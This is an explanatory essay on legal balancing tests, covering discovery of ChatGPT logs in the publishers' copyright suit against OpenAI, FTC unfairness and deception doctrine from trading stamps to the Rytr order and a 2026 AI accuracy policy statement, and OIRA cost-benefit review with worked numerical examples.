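Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 compelled production of the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and relying on the protective order, which restricts how the parties may use confidential evidence, would be inadequate. In December she refused to reconsider, finding that conversations containing copied text were relevant to the publishers' claims and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence, which relied partly on how much people used ChatGPT for unrelated purposes. She recognised the users' privacy interests but found the burden minimal.

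Her point about the defence was strong. If OpenAI argues that nearly all use of ChatGPT has nothing to do with news, its opponents need a way to check. Classifiers could have provided a partial check, but OpenAI would have been describing its own evidence. A search for identical words would probably have missed close paraphrases.

On 5 January 2026 Stein affirmed Wang's decision, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. That standard is deferential, so he did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance. OpenAI had argued that Wang overlooked its less intrusive proposal. Stein held that a judge need not order the least burdensome form of discovery, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

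OpenAI had also relied on a 2010 ruling that a judge should have limited the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls to the relevant ones. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, whereas the people on the calls had not known they were being recorded.

Sampling and the removal of identifying details had made the publishers' request much easier to grant. The sample contained at most about one in a thousand conversations, and OpenAI had already done most of the work. One of its engineers had estimated that removing the identifying details would take one colleague, working a fifth of their time, three to four weeks, plus computing costs. By contrast, reviewing 20 million conversations by hand at the newspaper's rate of at least $12.50 an entry would have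 cost at least $250 million.

But removing details also makes the evidence less useful. OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. According to the publishers' joint filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026), Wang called the result "unusable". Heavier redaction protects users better but can remove the text that the publishers need to compare with their articles.

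In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had made false sworn statements about the difficulty of searching its logs and that it already held 78 million conversations without identifying details. They also alleged that OpenAI had replaced about 10 per cent of the sample, partly because it had deleted conversations after Wang ordered it to preserve them. They argued that the replacements made the sample less representative. The margins in the table do not account for any such bias. OpenAI has maintained that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool of data as the sample.

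The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, but OpenAI has used it in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations. The publishers had predicted 200 to 1,200, but their estimate covered all relevant output, not only verbatim copying.

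### When a judge can change the order

A judge can issue a discovery order on incomplete information because the order is easy to revise. On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she refused to reconsider but left OpenAI free to ask again, and told both sides to come to a hearing prepared to discuss sampling and proportionality. In October, after the parties reached an agreement, she ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations.

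The judge also hears from opponents who have reason to test each other's figures. The publishers based much of their sanctions motion on a second round of sworn questioning of OpenAI's witness, which Wang had ordered because he came unprepared to the first. This checking takes a lot of time and litigation. The publishers counted at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings over about two years, and the sanctions motion is a dispute about whether the original claim of burden was honest.

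Legislatures seldom have these tools. Companies tell them what a bill will cost, but opponents rarely get to question those companies' engineers under oath. Changing the law later takes another vote. A court reviewing a statute can usually only uphold it or block some or all of it, and cannot order a cheaper version and see how it works. The benefits of a statute are also harder to estimate, because it covers future disputes whose number and value nobody knows. In a lawsuit against the chatbot startup described earlier, a judge could order it to search one month of safety logs before deciding about the other eleven, while the legislature had to choose twelve months before any investigator had opened a log.

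## Unfairness under Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American consumer markets, prohibit a business practice as "unfair" if its harm to consumers outweighs its benefits to consumers or competition. The government has to prove that the injury is large enough to justify the prohibition, whereas in disability law and discovery, the party that would have to pay argues that the burden is too heavy. Section 5 does not name specific products or technologies, so the Commission could apply it to facial recognition and AI writing tools without waiting for Congress.

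The FTC has up to five commissioners, who decide whether to bring a case. They can sue in federal court or have an administrative law judge hold a trial within the agency. After an agency trial, the commissioners hear any appeal themselves, and a company that loses can seek review in a federal appeals court. Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, so judges have examined few of the Commission's theories about new technology.

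### From trading stamps to a statute

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition", and in 1938 it extended the ban to "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It defined neither phrase. In 1964, while writing a rule on cigarette warnings, the Commission listed three considerations for judging unfairness: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers.

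The Supreme Court repeated that list in a footnote to *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co.* (1972). The company sold S&H Green Stamps to shops, which gave them to customers to exchange for household goods. It had sued to stop other businesses from trading in the stamps, and the Commission called this unfair. The Court held that the Commission could protect consumers from practices that did not violate the antitrust laws. But it refused to uphold the Commission's order, because the Commission had not properly justified it on that ground.

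The footnote attached no weights to the three considerations and did not require a practice to meet all of them. In 1978 the Commission proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the *Washington Post* objected that the plan would make the agency a "great national nanny". Congress then barred the Commission from basing such a rule on unfairness.

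In December 1980, under pressure from the Senate, the commissioners published a Policy Statement on Unfairness that made consumer injury the main test. The injury had to be substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The commissioners dropped immoral or unscrupulous conduct as a separate ground, explaining that the Commission had never relied on it alone to decide a case.

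Congress made the three-part test binding in 1994. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the Commission has no authority to declare a practice unfair unless it "causes or is likely to cause" an injury that meets all three conditions. Congress left the word "unfair" in Section 5 unchanged, but companies could now cite a statutory definition of it against the agency.

### The three parts

**Substantial injury** usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Small losses can qualify if enough people suffer them. In the 1980s the Commission acted against Orkin, a pest-control company that had promised customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it. Orkin collected about $7 million more from 207,000 customers, or roughly $34 each. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the finding of unfairness in 1988. Under the 1980 statement, speculative harm does not count and emotional harm ordinarily does not.

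An injury is **not reasonably avoidable** if consumers had no fair chance to protect themselves from it. If shoppers can see that a product is bad and buy another, the seller will usually lose business to competitors without government action. One of the commissioners' examples of an obstacle involved a company whose salesmen took apart people's furnaces and then refused to reassemble them. Hidden practices are another obstacle. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that rival products do not make an injury avoidable if consumers cannot detect the practice.

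**Not outweighed by countervailing benefits** is the balancing step. Benefits include lower prices, convenience and new products. The 1980 statement also counts the burdens a remedy would place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate, so the test has allowed arguments about foregone innovation from the start. A company's own expense matters mainly because customers may end up paying it. The statute does not require the injury to exceed the benefits, so a practice would still be unfair if the two were equal, though the Commission would have to prove that they were.

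Under Section 45(n), the Commission may still treat established public policies as evidence of unfairness, but not as the "primary basis" for a finding. The 1980 statement had already required such policies to be clear and widely shared, which excludes the decision of a single state or court.

### Tractors that sprayed burning fuel

In *International Harvester* (1984), the Commission applied the test to a rare but terrible accident. Engine heat raised the pressure in the fuel tanks of some of the company's gasoline tractors. If the driver loosened the cap while the tractor was hot, gasoline could shoot out and ignite, a hazard engineers called "fuel geysering".

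The company made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors. Over about forty years, geysering killed at least one person and burned eleven others, many of them severely. That is about one casualty for every 108,000 tractors, or less than 0.001 per cent.

The Commission nevertheless found the injury substantial because the burns were so serious. It also found that farmers could not reasonably have avoided it. They could have left the fuel cap closed, but they did not know that opening it could kill them, because the manuals told drivers not to refuel a hot tractor without warning that the fuel might erupt.

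The company benefited from not warning owners by saving the cost of a warning. The warning it eventually mailed to them cost about $2.8 million, or a little over $2 for every tractor it had made. If an early warning had prevented all twelve casualties, it would have cost about $233,000 per casualty prevented. If it had prevented only half of them, because some drivers ignored it or were hurt before anyone understood the hazard, it would have cost about $467,000 for each. The Commission did not assign a dollar value to a burn or a death, but it concluded that the expense was small compared with the injuries.

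The Commission's staff had also argued that the company deceived buyers, because selling a tractor implies that it is reasonably safe, but the commissioners rejected this. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, quotes their explanation that they could not call pure omissions deceptive "without expanding that concept virtually without limits". Buyers may have mistaken beliefs about countless features of a product, and a seller cannot correct them all. Unfairness, unlike deception, required the Commission to ask whether a particular warning was worth giving, and a $2 warning about a fatal fire clearly was. The commissioners found a violation but issued no order, since the company no longer made the tractors and had already warned their owners.

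The risk per tractor was tiny, but there were so many tractors that the expected number of casualties was twelve, and the chance that nobody would be hurt was less than one in 100,000. A harm that is improbable for each customer can therefore be almost certain to occur somewhere in the market. But the probability of a single accident that would hurt everyone at once does not rise with the number of customers.

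### How likely is "likely"?

The Commission's case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, involved a harm that might never happen. An employee had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on a work computer. The program also made available a 1,718-page insurance file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and medical test codes of about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008. Nobody proved that an identity thief had done the same, or that any patient had lost money.

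The administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015. He read "likely to cause" as meaning that harm was probable, and held that the Commission's lawyers had shown only that it was possible. In July 2016 the commissioners reversed him. They held that exposing patients' medical information was itself a substantial injury. They also held that "likely" depended on both the probability of a harm and its size, so a practice could be unfair if the potential injury was large, even if its probability was low.

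The two readings can produce different results. Suppose one practice has a 2 per cent chance of causing $50 million of harm and another has a 90 per cent chance of causing $100,000. The expected loss, or probability multiplied by size, is $1 million for the first and $90,000 for the second. Under the judge's reading, the Commission could act only against the second. Under the commissioners' reading, it could also act against the first, which has an expected loss more than ten times as large.

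But Congress wrote "likely", and in ordinary English an event with a 2 per cent chance is not likely. The commissioners' reading also makes it hard to say which harms are too remote, since a large enough imagined disaster could count even if it were extremely improbable. Only the rule against speculative harm would then exclude far-fetched cases, and it sets no numerical threshold either.

In November 2016 the Eleventh Circuit suspended the Commission's order while LabMD appealed. The judges did not think it reasonable to read "likely" to include harms with a low likelihood. They also doubted that an intangible harm to privacy was enough under Section 5. But they were deciding only whether LabMD had a serious case, so their remarks did not settle the law.

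In its final decision, *LabMD, Inc. v. FTC* (2018), the court assumed without deciding that LabMD's poor security had been unfair, and struck down the order for a different reason. The Commission had ordered LabMD to create a "reasonably designed" security programme without saying what it had to contain. The judges imagined a later hearing at which the Commission's expert said that a certain precaution was necessary and the company's expert disagreed. The order would give a judge no way to choose between them, yet the company could face penalties for guessing wrong. The Commission has since written more specific security orders.

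The court also suggested that an unfairness finding must rest on a policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law (law that judges have developed case by case). In LabMD's case, it assumed that the policy came from the common law of negligence. On this view, consumer injury alone would not make a practice unfair, so public policy would have a larger role than 45(n) appears to give it.

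### Whether a balancing test gives fair notice

The Constitution requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law forbids before punishing them. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a hotel company argued that it could not determine from a three-part balancing test which computer security measures to adopt.

Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the Commission, they stole payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham's hotels allegedly stored card numbers in readable text, and one system used its manufacturer's name as both username and password.

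The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for the Commission. Because Section 5 is a civil law that regulates business, Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not to a list of required measures. The judges read 45(n) as requiring companies to weigh the probability and expected size of the harm their customers could not avoid against what stronger security would cost those customers. They accepted that some cases would be close, but held that the Constitution does not require a standard clear enough to prevent this. After the second intrusion, Wyndham had little reason to think its own case was close.

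Wyndham also argued that if the Commission could regulate its passwords, it could sue supermarkets that were careless about sweeping up banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune from liability if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

*Wyndham* and the 2018 *LabMD* decision are compatible, though companies sometimes cite them as opposites. *Wyndham* concerned the statute, which can be general because it applies to every business. The Commission wrote the order in *LabMD* for one company after studying that company's failings, so it could have specified the missing precautions.

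Companies have less notice of what Section 5 requires when a technology is new. Wyndham could have read the Commission's 2007 guide to data security and its complaints against other companies. A developer whose product has no predecessor has only the balancing test to guide it, and must estimate harms that nobody has yet measured.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

In December 2023 the Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly. Between 2012 and 2020 the company used it in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other misconduct. When the system matched a customer to a stored photograph, employees received an alert with instructions, such as to follow the customer or ask them to leave.

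The Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single stored image, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl after one false match. The Commission also alleged that false matches were more common in shops in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods.

The injuries included lost access to medicine, wrongful searches and humiliation. Customers could not avoid these injuries, because Rite Aid had not told them about the system and had told employees not to mention it. A system that deterred theft might have kept prices down. But the Commission objected to Rite Aid's use of poor photographs and its failure to test the system's accuracy or track its errors, not to all facial recognition. The relevant benefit was therefore the money Rite Aid saved by skipping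 those precautions, rather than the whole value of catching thieves. Rite Aid denied the allegations but agreed not to use the technology for security for five years, so no court weighed the injuries against the benefits.

### The Rytr order

Rytr sells a writing assistant with more than 40 tools for text such as emails, blog posts and song lyrics. One tool drafted customer reviews. A user typed in a product title or a few keywords and chose a tone, and Rytr produced up to three versions. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text with all the tools.

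In September 2024 the Commission charged Rytr with supplying the means to deceive consumers and with an unfair practice. The majority argued that the drafts contained specific details that users had not supplied, so a review posted without changes would almost certainly be false. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The Commission made the order final in December 2024, with two commissioners dissenting.

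The majority's best evidence was the number of drafts. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, repeats the figures: 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. If each group includes the smaller ones, the 630 subscribers had generated at least 380,000 drafts. Holyoak replied that the Commission had no evidence that anyone had posted any of them. The majority also had not stated how long the subscribers took to generate the drafts, which for the heavy users could have been months or years.

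The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of Rytr's tool. The majority maintained that it had no legitimate use, or only a trivial one. Holyoak counted the time that users saved and the honest reviews that people might not otherwise have written, which would help other shoppers and honest competitors. In her view, even an inaccurate draft might be useful. For example, a draft that mentioned shedding might remind a dog owner that a shampoo had made the dog shed more, leading to a more informative review. She also counted unlimited use of a whole set of tools as a benefit, since subscribers did not have to worry about running out of words.

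| | Majority in 2024 | Dissenters in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What Rytr sold | A way to mass-produce fake reviews | A drafting aid, bundled with dozens of others |
| Injury | False reviews mislead shoppers and take sales from honest sellers | Speculative, since nobody had shown that a user posted a draft |
| Benefits | None, or trivial | Saved time, new ideas, more honest reviews, unlimited use |
| Remedy | A ban on all review-writing services | No order |

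Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dealt with the deception charge but relied on a similar argument about uses. Pencils, printers and word processors can help someone write a false review. Ferguson would have held the seller of a tool with lawful uses responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law. But he accepted that the Commission could ban a product with no reasonable use except deception, so his disagreement with the majority was partly about the facts.

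In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an unfairness finding against a company whose software let people create cheques without proving that they controlled the bank account. The software also had honest users, but the company had frozen more than 13,000 accounts for fraud, so the Commission could show real losses that the company knew about. Similar evidence might have settled the matter of Rytr, but the Commission had none.

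The dissenters were right that the majority had left obvious benefits out of the balance. They were less convincing about the heaviest users, who were unlikely to have honest opinions about 10,000 products. Both points support a narrower order that stopped bulk generation and left occasional users alone. A member of the public had suggested requiring Rytr to restrict requests clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk, but the FTC replied that the total ban was appropriately broad and kept it. In the terms of the log-retention example, the majority had weighed the whole tool when it could have weighed only the part that did most of the harm.

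In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the Commission to review its past orders and to seek to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the Commission, now chaired by Ferguson, voted 2–0 to withdraw the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under the plan.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects both of the 2024 charges. On deception, the commissioners found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing material itself, or that it knew or had reason to know that customers were using its drafts to break the law. They added that the tool had honest uses. On unfairness, they applied 45(n) and found that their predecessors had not alleged facts showing that injury was likely. They also found that their predecessors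 had dismissed the tool's benefits "[w]ithout any empirical or even qualitative evidence", even though they described a tool that quickly wrote detailed reviews. The commissioners reasoned that because Rytr had broken no law, the original order could not benefit consumers and therefore unduly burdened innovation.

The word "unduly" mattered little in that reasoning. If an order has no benefit, any burden is too heavy, so the commissioners did not need to measure the burden, and they did not try. They named no product that Rytr or anyone else had abandoned because of the order, and Rytr had stopped offering the review tool before the settlement became public. They were mainly concerned about the effect Holyoak had described in 2024, that other developers follow such settlements and change their plans to avoid being next. That effect may be real, but showing it would require evidence from those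 companies. Both the 2024 majority and the 2025 commissioners judged their side of the balance largely from the product's description.

### Deception and the AI accuracy statement

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on 1 July to carry out an executive order, concerns deception. By choosing this theory over unfairness, the Commission avoided having to weigh a practice's benefits against its harms. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something that would probably affect their choices.

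The statement appears to have still been a proposal in early December. The public could comment until 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August.

The Commission argues that AI companies have told customers in their marketing, expressly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer possible, so a company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other objective may deceive them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception, although false claims about how often they occur might. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, but the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

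The Commission would apply this even when a company altered its system to comply with state law. Its main example is a Colorado law under which AI companies could be liable for discriminatory results. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to assess applicants, and the developer adjusts it, without telling anyone, so that it no longer rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from other groups. Under the unfairness test, fairer access to loans would count as a benefit to consumers, and Sayyed argues that legal compliance would too. Under the deception test, only the mismatch between what the developer led people to expect and what it did would matter.

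The FTC has good reason not to balance the costs and benefits of ordinary deception, because a lie about a product rarely benefits buyers and the seller can usually stop telling it at little cost. That reason is weaker when the alleged lie is an impression that consumers form without the company stating it. Moriarty, who advised the previous FTC chair, sees this as the problem the commissioners identified in *International Harvester*, where they refused to treat the mere sale of a tractor as a promise of safety. The 2026 statement relies heavily on a similarly broad promise of neutrality, though the Commission quotes some marketing slogans to support it.

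Sayyed argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to be promises, and that the Commission should have to show what consumers understood, using surveys or similar evidence. The statement cites a figure that users accept more than 90 per cent of answers without checking them, which may show that people rely on AI but not what they think its developers trained it to do. They might well expect a system to balance accuracy against safety and the law, which the Commission accepts that systems often do.

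The statement also exempts some undisclosed objectives, including refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed argues that nothing in deception law explains these exceptions, because an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from the requested answer just as an ideologically altered answer does. The exceptions make more sense as judgments that some forms of steering do more good than harm. The Commission would thus be weighing benefits against harms without having to prove either.

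The Commission would have had difficulty using unfairness instead. Sayyed thinks that receiving an answer the user finds politically disagreeable is closer to an emotional harm than to a substantial injury, and that the benefits of safety and legal compliance would weigh against a finding of unfairness. If a company disclosed its objectives, users could often avoid the harm by switching to another chatbot. The recent executive order behind the statement would also be weak evidence, since it is not a long-established and widely shared public policy.

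The Commission suggests that federal law may override a state law that requires deception. But under the Commission's own theory, a company could usually obey both by disclosing what it had changed. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the advocacy group EPIC, goes further, arguing that obeying a state's AI law is not deceptive at all and that an agency cannot displace such laws with a policy statement. Even if the Commission adopts the statement, it would have to persuade a court in an actual case, where the company could contest what its customers had understood.

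## Cost-benefit review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews important federal regulations before agencies publish them. It compares a rule's costs with its benefits to society as a whole, whereas other balancing standards compare a burden with something narrower, such as an employer's resources or the value of evidence to one lawsuit. OIRA has no authority over state laws or acts of Congress, but its guidance is the most detailed official account of how to measure a burden and what to weigh it against. Anyone asked to decide whether a state AI law imposes an "undue" burden might therefore borrow from it.

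### The path of a rule

*Executive Order 12866* (2025), which President Clinton issued in 1993 and President Trump amended, sets out the review procedure. Each agency sends OIRA a list of its planned rules and marks those it considers "significant". A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, materially harm an industry, jobs or public health, conflict with another agency's work, or raise new legal or policy issues. OIRA then has ten working days to mark any others as significant.

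For each significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule has a large economic effect, the agency must also quantify, as far as it can, the costs and benefits of both the rule and reasonable alternatives. OIRA publishes a list of the rules under review. In August 2026, for example, *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* listed a proposed Homeland Security rule on fees for a programme that lets foreign students work in the United States, and marked it as economically significant.

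OIRA normally has 90 days to finish its review. It can clear the draft, suggest changes, or return it with a written explanation. If OIRA and the agency cannot settle a dispute, the President decides, or the Vice President does at the President's request. The agency generally cannot publish the rule until the review ends or the time runs out. After the agency publishes a proposal and collects public comments, OIRA reviews the final version as well.

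Graham and Noe, who worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush, defend its review role in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026). They argue that an agency devoted to one mission can pursue it past the point where it does more good than harm, and that OIRA sees the effects on everyone else. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, was less sure of the office's independence. He wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that when the analysis conflicted with what a president wanted, the president almost always won.

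### "Outweigh" and "justify"

Reagan's Executive Order 12291 (1981) required that the potential benefits to society of any regulatory action "outweigh the potential costs to society", unless a statute required otherwise. The order did not explain how agencies could show this when many costs and benefits could not be quantified, according to a 1981 commentary on the Cato Institute's website.

Clinton's order replaced Reagan's. An agency must now make "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs", while recognising that some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify.

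Suppose a rule on accessible payment terminals would cost shops $45 million a year and save blind customers time worth $40 million. Those customers would also no longer have to tell a cashier their PIN, but nobody has a reliable price for that privacy. An official who read "outweigh" as a comparison of dollar totals would reject the rule. Under "justify", the agency could adopt it by explaining why the privacy was worth at least the $5 million difference.

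In practice, Reagan's and Clinton's executive orders are closer than their wording suggests. Reagan's also required agencies to describe effects they could not price, and Clinton's still tells them to choose the approach that maximises net benefits, meaning benefits minus costs. The Center for Progressive Reform, which criticises cost-benefit analysis, argues that maximising net benefits in the strict sense requires a price for every effect. But Clinton's order counts fairness and the distribution of gains and losses among the net benefits, and those have no standard price. Agencies therefore have some freedom to decide how much of the case for a rule to make in dollars.

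### Circular A-4

The budget office's Circular A-4, issued in 2003, turns the order into a series of steps. Suppose, for example, that a federal agency wanted to require every chatbot company to keep safety logs for a year, as the hypothetical state law did.

The agency would first explain why the rule is needed, usually by identifying a market failure. For example, customers cannot tell which chatbot companies keep good records until something goes wrong, so a company gains few customers by keeping its logs longer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* (2026) criticises this starting point because government can fail too, and a market failure does not prove that a rule would help.

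Next comes the baseline, here the three months of logs that the startups already keep.

The agency would then compare alternatives, normally including one stricter and one looser than its preferred option. In the earlier example, each of the 400 startups pays $5,000 for each extra month, and investigators need logs for 25 complaints that arrive in months four to six and five that arrive in months seven to twelve. The table uses an assumed public benefit of $2,000 each time an investigator uses a log.

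| Length of retention | Added cost | Added complaints served | Added benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (baseline) | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Six months | $6 million | 10,000 | $20 million | $14 million |
| Twelve months | $18 million | 12,000 | $24 million | $6 million |

The benefits of a twelve-month rule justify its costs, exceeding them by $6 million. A six-month rule would have net benefits of $14 million, because the last six months add $12 million in costs and only $4 million in benefits. An analyst who compared the twelve-month rule only with the status quo would miss this.

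Finally, the agency would report the effects that the table leaves out. It should give numbers for effects it can count but not value in dollars, such as how many sensitive conversations would stay on servers longer, and describe the rest in words. To choose twelve months over six, the agency would have to explain why the net value of these effects over the extra months was at least $8 million. The executive order also lists incentives for innovation among the effects to consider, and the circular directs agencies to report how uncertain their estimates are.

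President Biden's budget office replaced Circular A-4 in November 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 text in January 2025. Cordes, who reviewed the draft revision for the budget office, describes it in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). The draft gave agencies more room to count effects outside the United States and encouraged them to consider giving extra weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes. Cordes agreed that the old circular needed updating but opposed merging fairness and efficiency into one figure. He preferred to show unweighted totals first and let elected officials decide how much the distribution mattered.

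### The value of a statistical life

Agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare a safety rule's cost with the deaths it would prevent. The figure adds up what many people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. Economists infer these amounts largely from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs.

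The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. If a rule required a $20 collision warning in each of a million new cars, and the device reduced each driver's chance of being killed by 1 in 500,000 over the life of the car, the rule would prevent two deaths on average. Its benefit would be $28.4 million and its cost $20 million, or $28.40 and $20 per driver.

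Whether a device's benefits exceed its costs depends partly on the value of a statistical life, which is set independently of the device. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set this value at $9.1 million and directed analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Scaled up in proportion to the current value, those alternatives would be about $8.1 million and $20.1 million.

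The other choice is the discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. The 2003 circular calls for calculations at 3 and 7 per cent a year, while the withdrawn revision used 2 per cent by default. The table assumes that the $20 million is spent at once.

| Assumption | Value of the two lives | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard value, deaths prevented immediately | $28.4 million | +$8.4 million |
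| Low value | $16.2 million | −$3.8 million |
| High value | $40.3 million | +$20.3 million |
| Standard value, deaths prevented in ten years, 2% | $23.3 million | +$3.3 million |
| The same, 3% | $21.1 million | +$1.1 million |
| The same, 7% | $14.4 million | −$5.6 million |

Cordes thought that a discount rate of about 3 per cent, with alternatives of 2 and 4 or 5, would be easier to defend than the 1.7 per cent in the 2023 draft. The choice of rate matters little for a rule whose benefits arrive within a year, but a great deal for rules against slow harms, such as cancer from pollution, because they cost money now and save lives decades later.

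### Ten repeals for each new rule

In January 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for elimination whenever they issue a new one. It also required the total added cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025, after subtracting savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero". Trump's first administration had required two repeals for each new rule.

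The regulatory budget under Order 14192 counts costs but not benefits. Suppose a safety rule costs companies $10 million a year and prevents $100 million of injuries. The rule would easily pass the cost-benefit test in Order 12866. Under Order 14192, however, the agency must first find ten rules to eliminate and enough savings to cover the $10 million. If the agency later repealed the safety rule, it would record a saving of $10 million a year, although society would be $90 million a year worse off. Agencies must still follow Order 12866, so in principle its cost-benefit analysis should prevent such a repeal.

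The budget has some merit because agencies have little reason to revisit old rules on their own. Clinton's order required agencies to review their existing rules periodically but set no target. However, the budget's target rewards repealing expensive rules whether or not they work.

The second change extended OIRA review to independent agencies such as the FTC. The White House's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), Executive Order 14215, requires them to submit their significant rules but exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Graham and Noe note that the American Bar Association's administrative law section had recommended this change since at least 1990. The FTC's cases against individual companies, including the one against Rytr, are not rules, so OIRA does not review them.

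### Faster reviews and "private-conduct liberty"

In autumn 2025, OIRA's memorandum M-25-36 shortened the review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to a presumptive maximum of 28 days for repeals that rest on factual evidence, and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers unlawful on their face. The memorandum allows more time for complicated cases. It also encourages agencies to repeal facially unlawful rules without first inviting public comment, on the theory that no comment could make them lawful.

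The memorandum lists considerations that agencies should weigh when they repeal a rule. One is "private-conduct liberty benefits", the value to people and companies of being free to do as they choose. Agencies should put a number on this where possible and otherwise describe it. They can also count the combined effect of several repeals, compare a rule's actual results with earlier predictions, and treat a history of few violations as evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

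Freedom has some value beyond the money saved. A ban on a harmless hobby, for example, would be a burden even if obeying it cost nothing. For most business rules, though, the agency has already counted the cost of compliance. If a startup saves $45,000 by discarding its logs after three months, and the agency adds a sum for the freedom to discard them, it has probably counted part of the same gain twice. The memorandum's list also covers only the people a repeal frees and leaves out those the rule protected.

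Shapiro thought the memorandum effectively told OIRA to ignore good analysis showing that a repeal would do harm. That is a little harsh, because the memorandum also warns agencies against relying on words alone when they could produce numbers. It contrasts a rule on pesticide disposal, for which an agency must calculate costs and benefits, with a rule on the use of the American flag on wine labels, for which it could not. Shapiro's point about time is stronger, since 28 days is a short time to find the mistakes in even a full analysis.

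### The 2025 tally

According to OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in the administration's first eight months, with savings of $211.8 billion.

Under OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, a new rule counts only if it is significant and imposes costs, while any final action that reduces costs counts as deregulatory, even a change to a guidance document or a form. OIRA reasons that significant rules impose most of the measurable costs and that small repeals are worth encouraging. Those are sensible reasons for an incentive, but this way of counting makes the ratio of deregulatory actions to new rules a poor measure of how much regulation there is.

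OIRA also assumes that savings last forever and converts them to a present value at a 7 per cent discount rate, so a saving of $14 million a year becomes $200 million. The $211.8 billion is therefore equivalent to about $14.8 billion a year.

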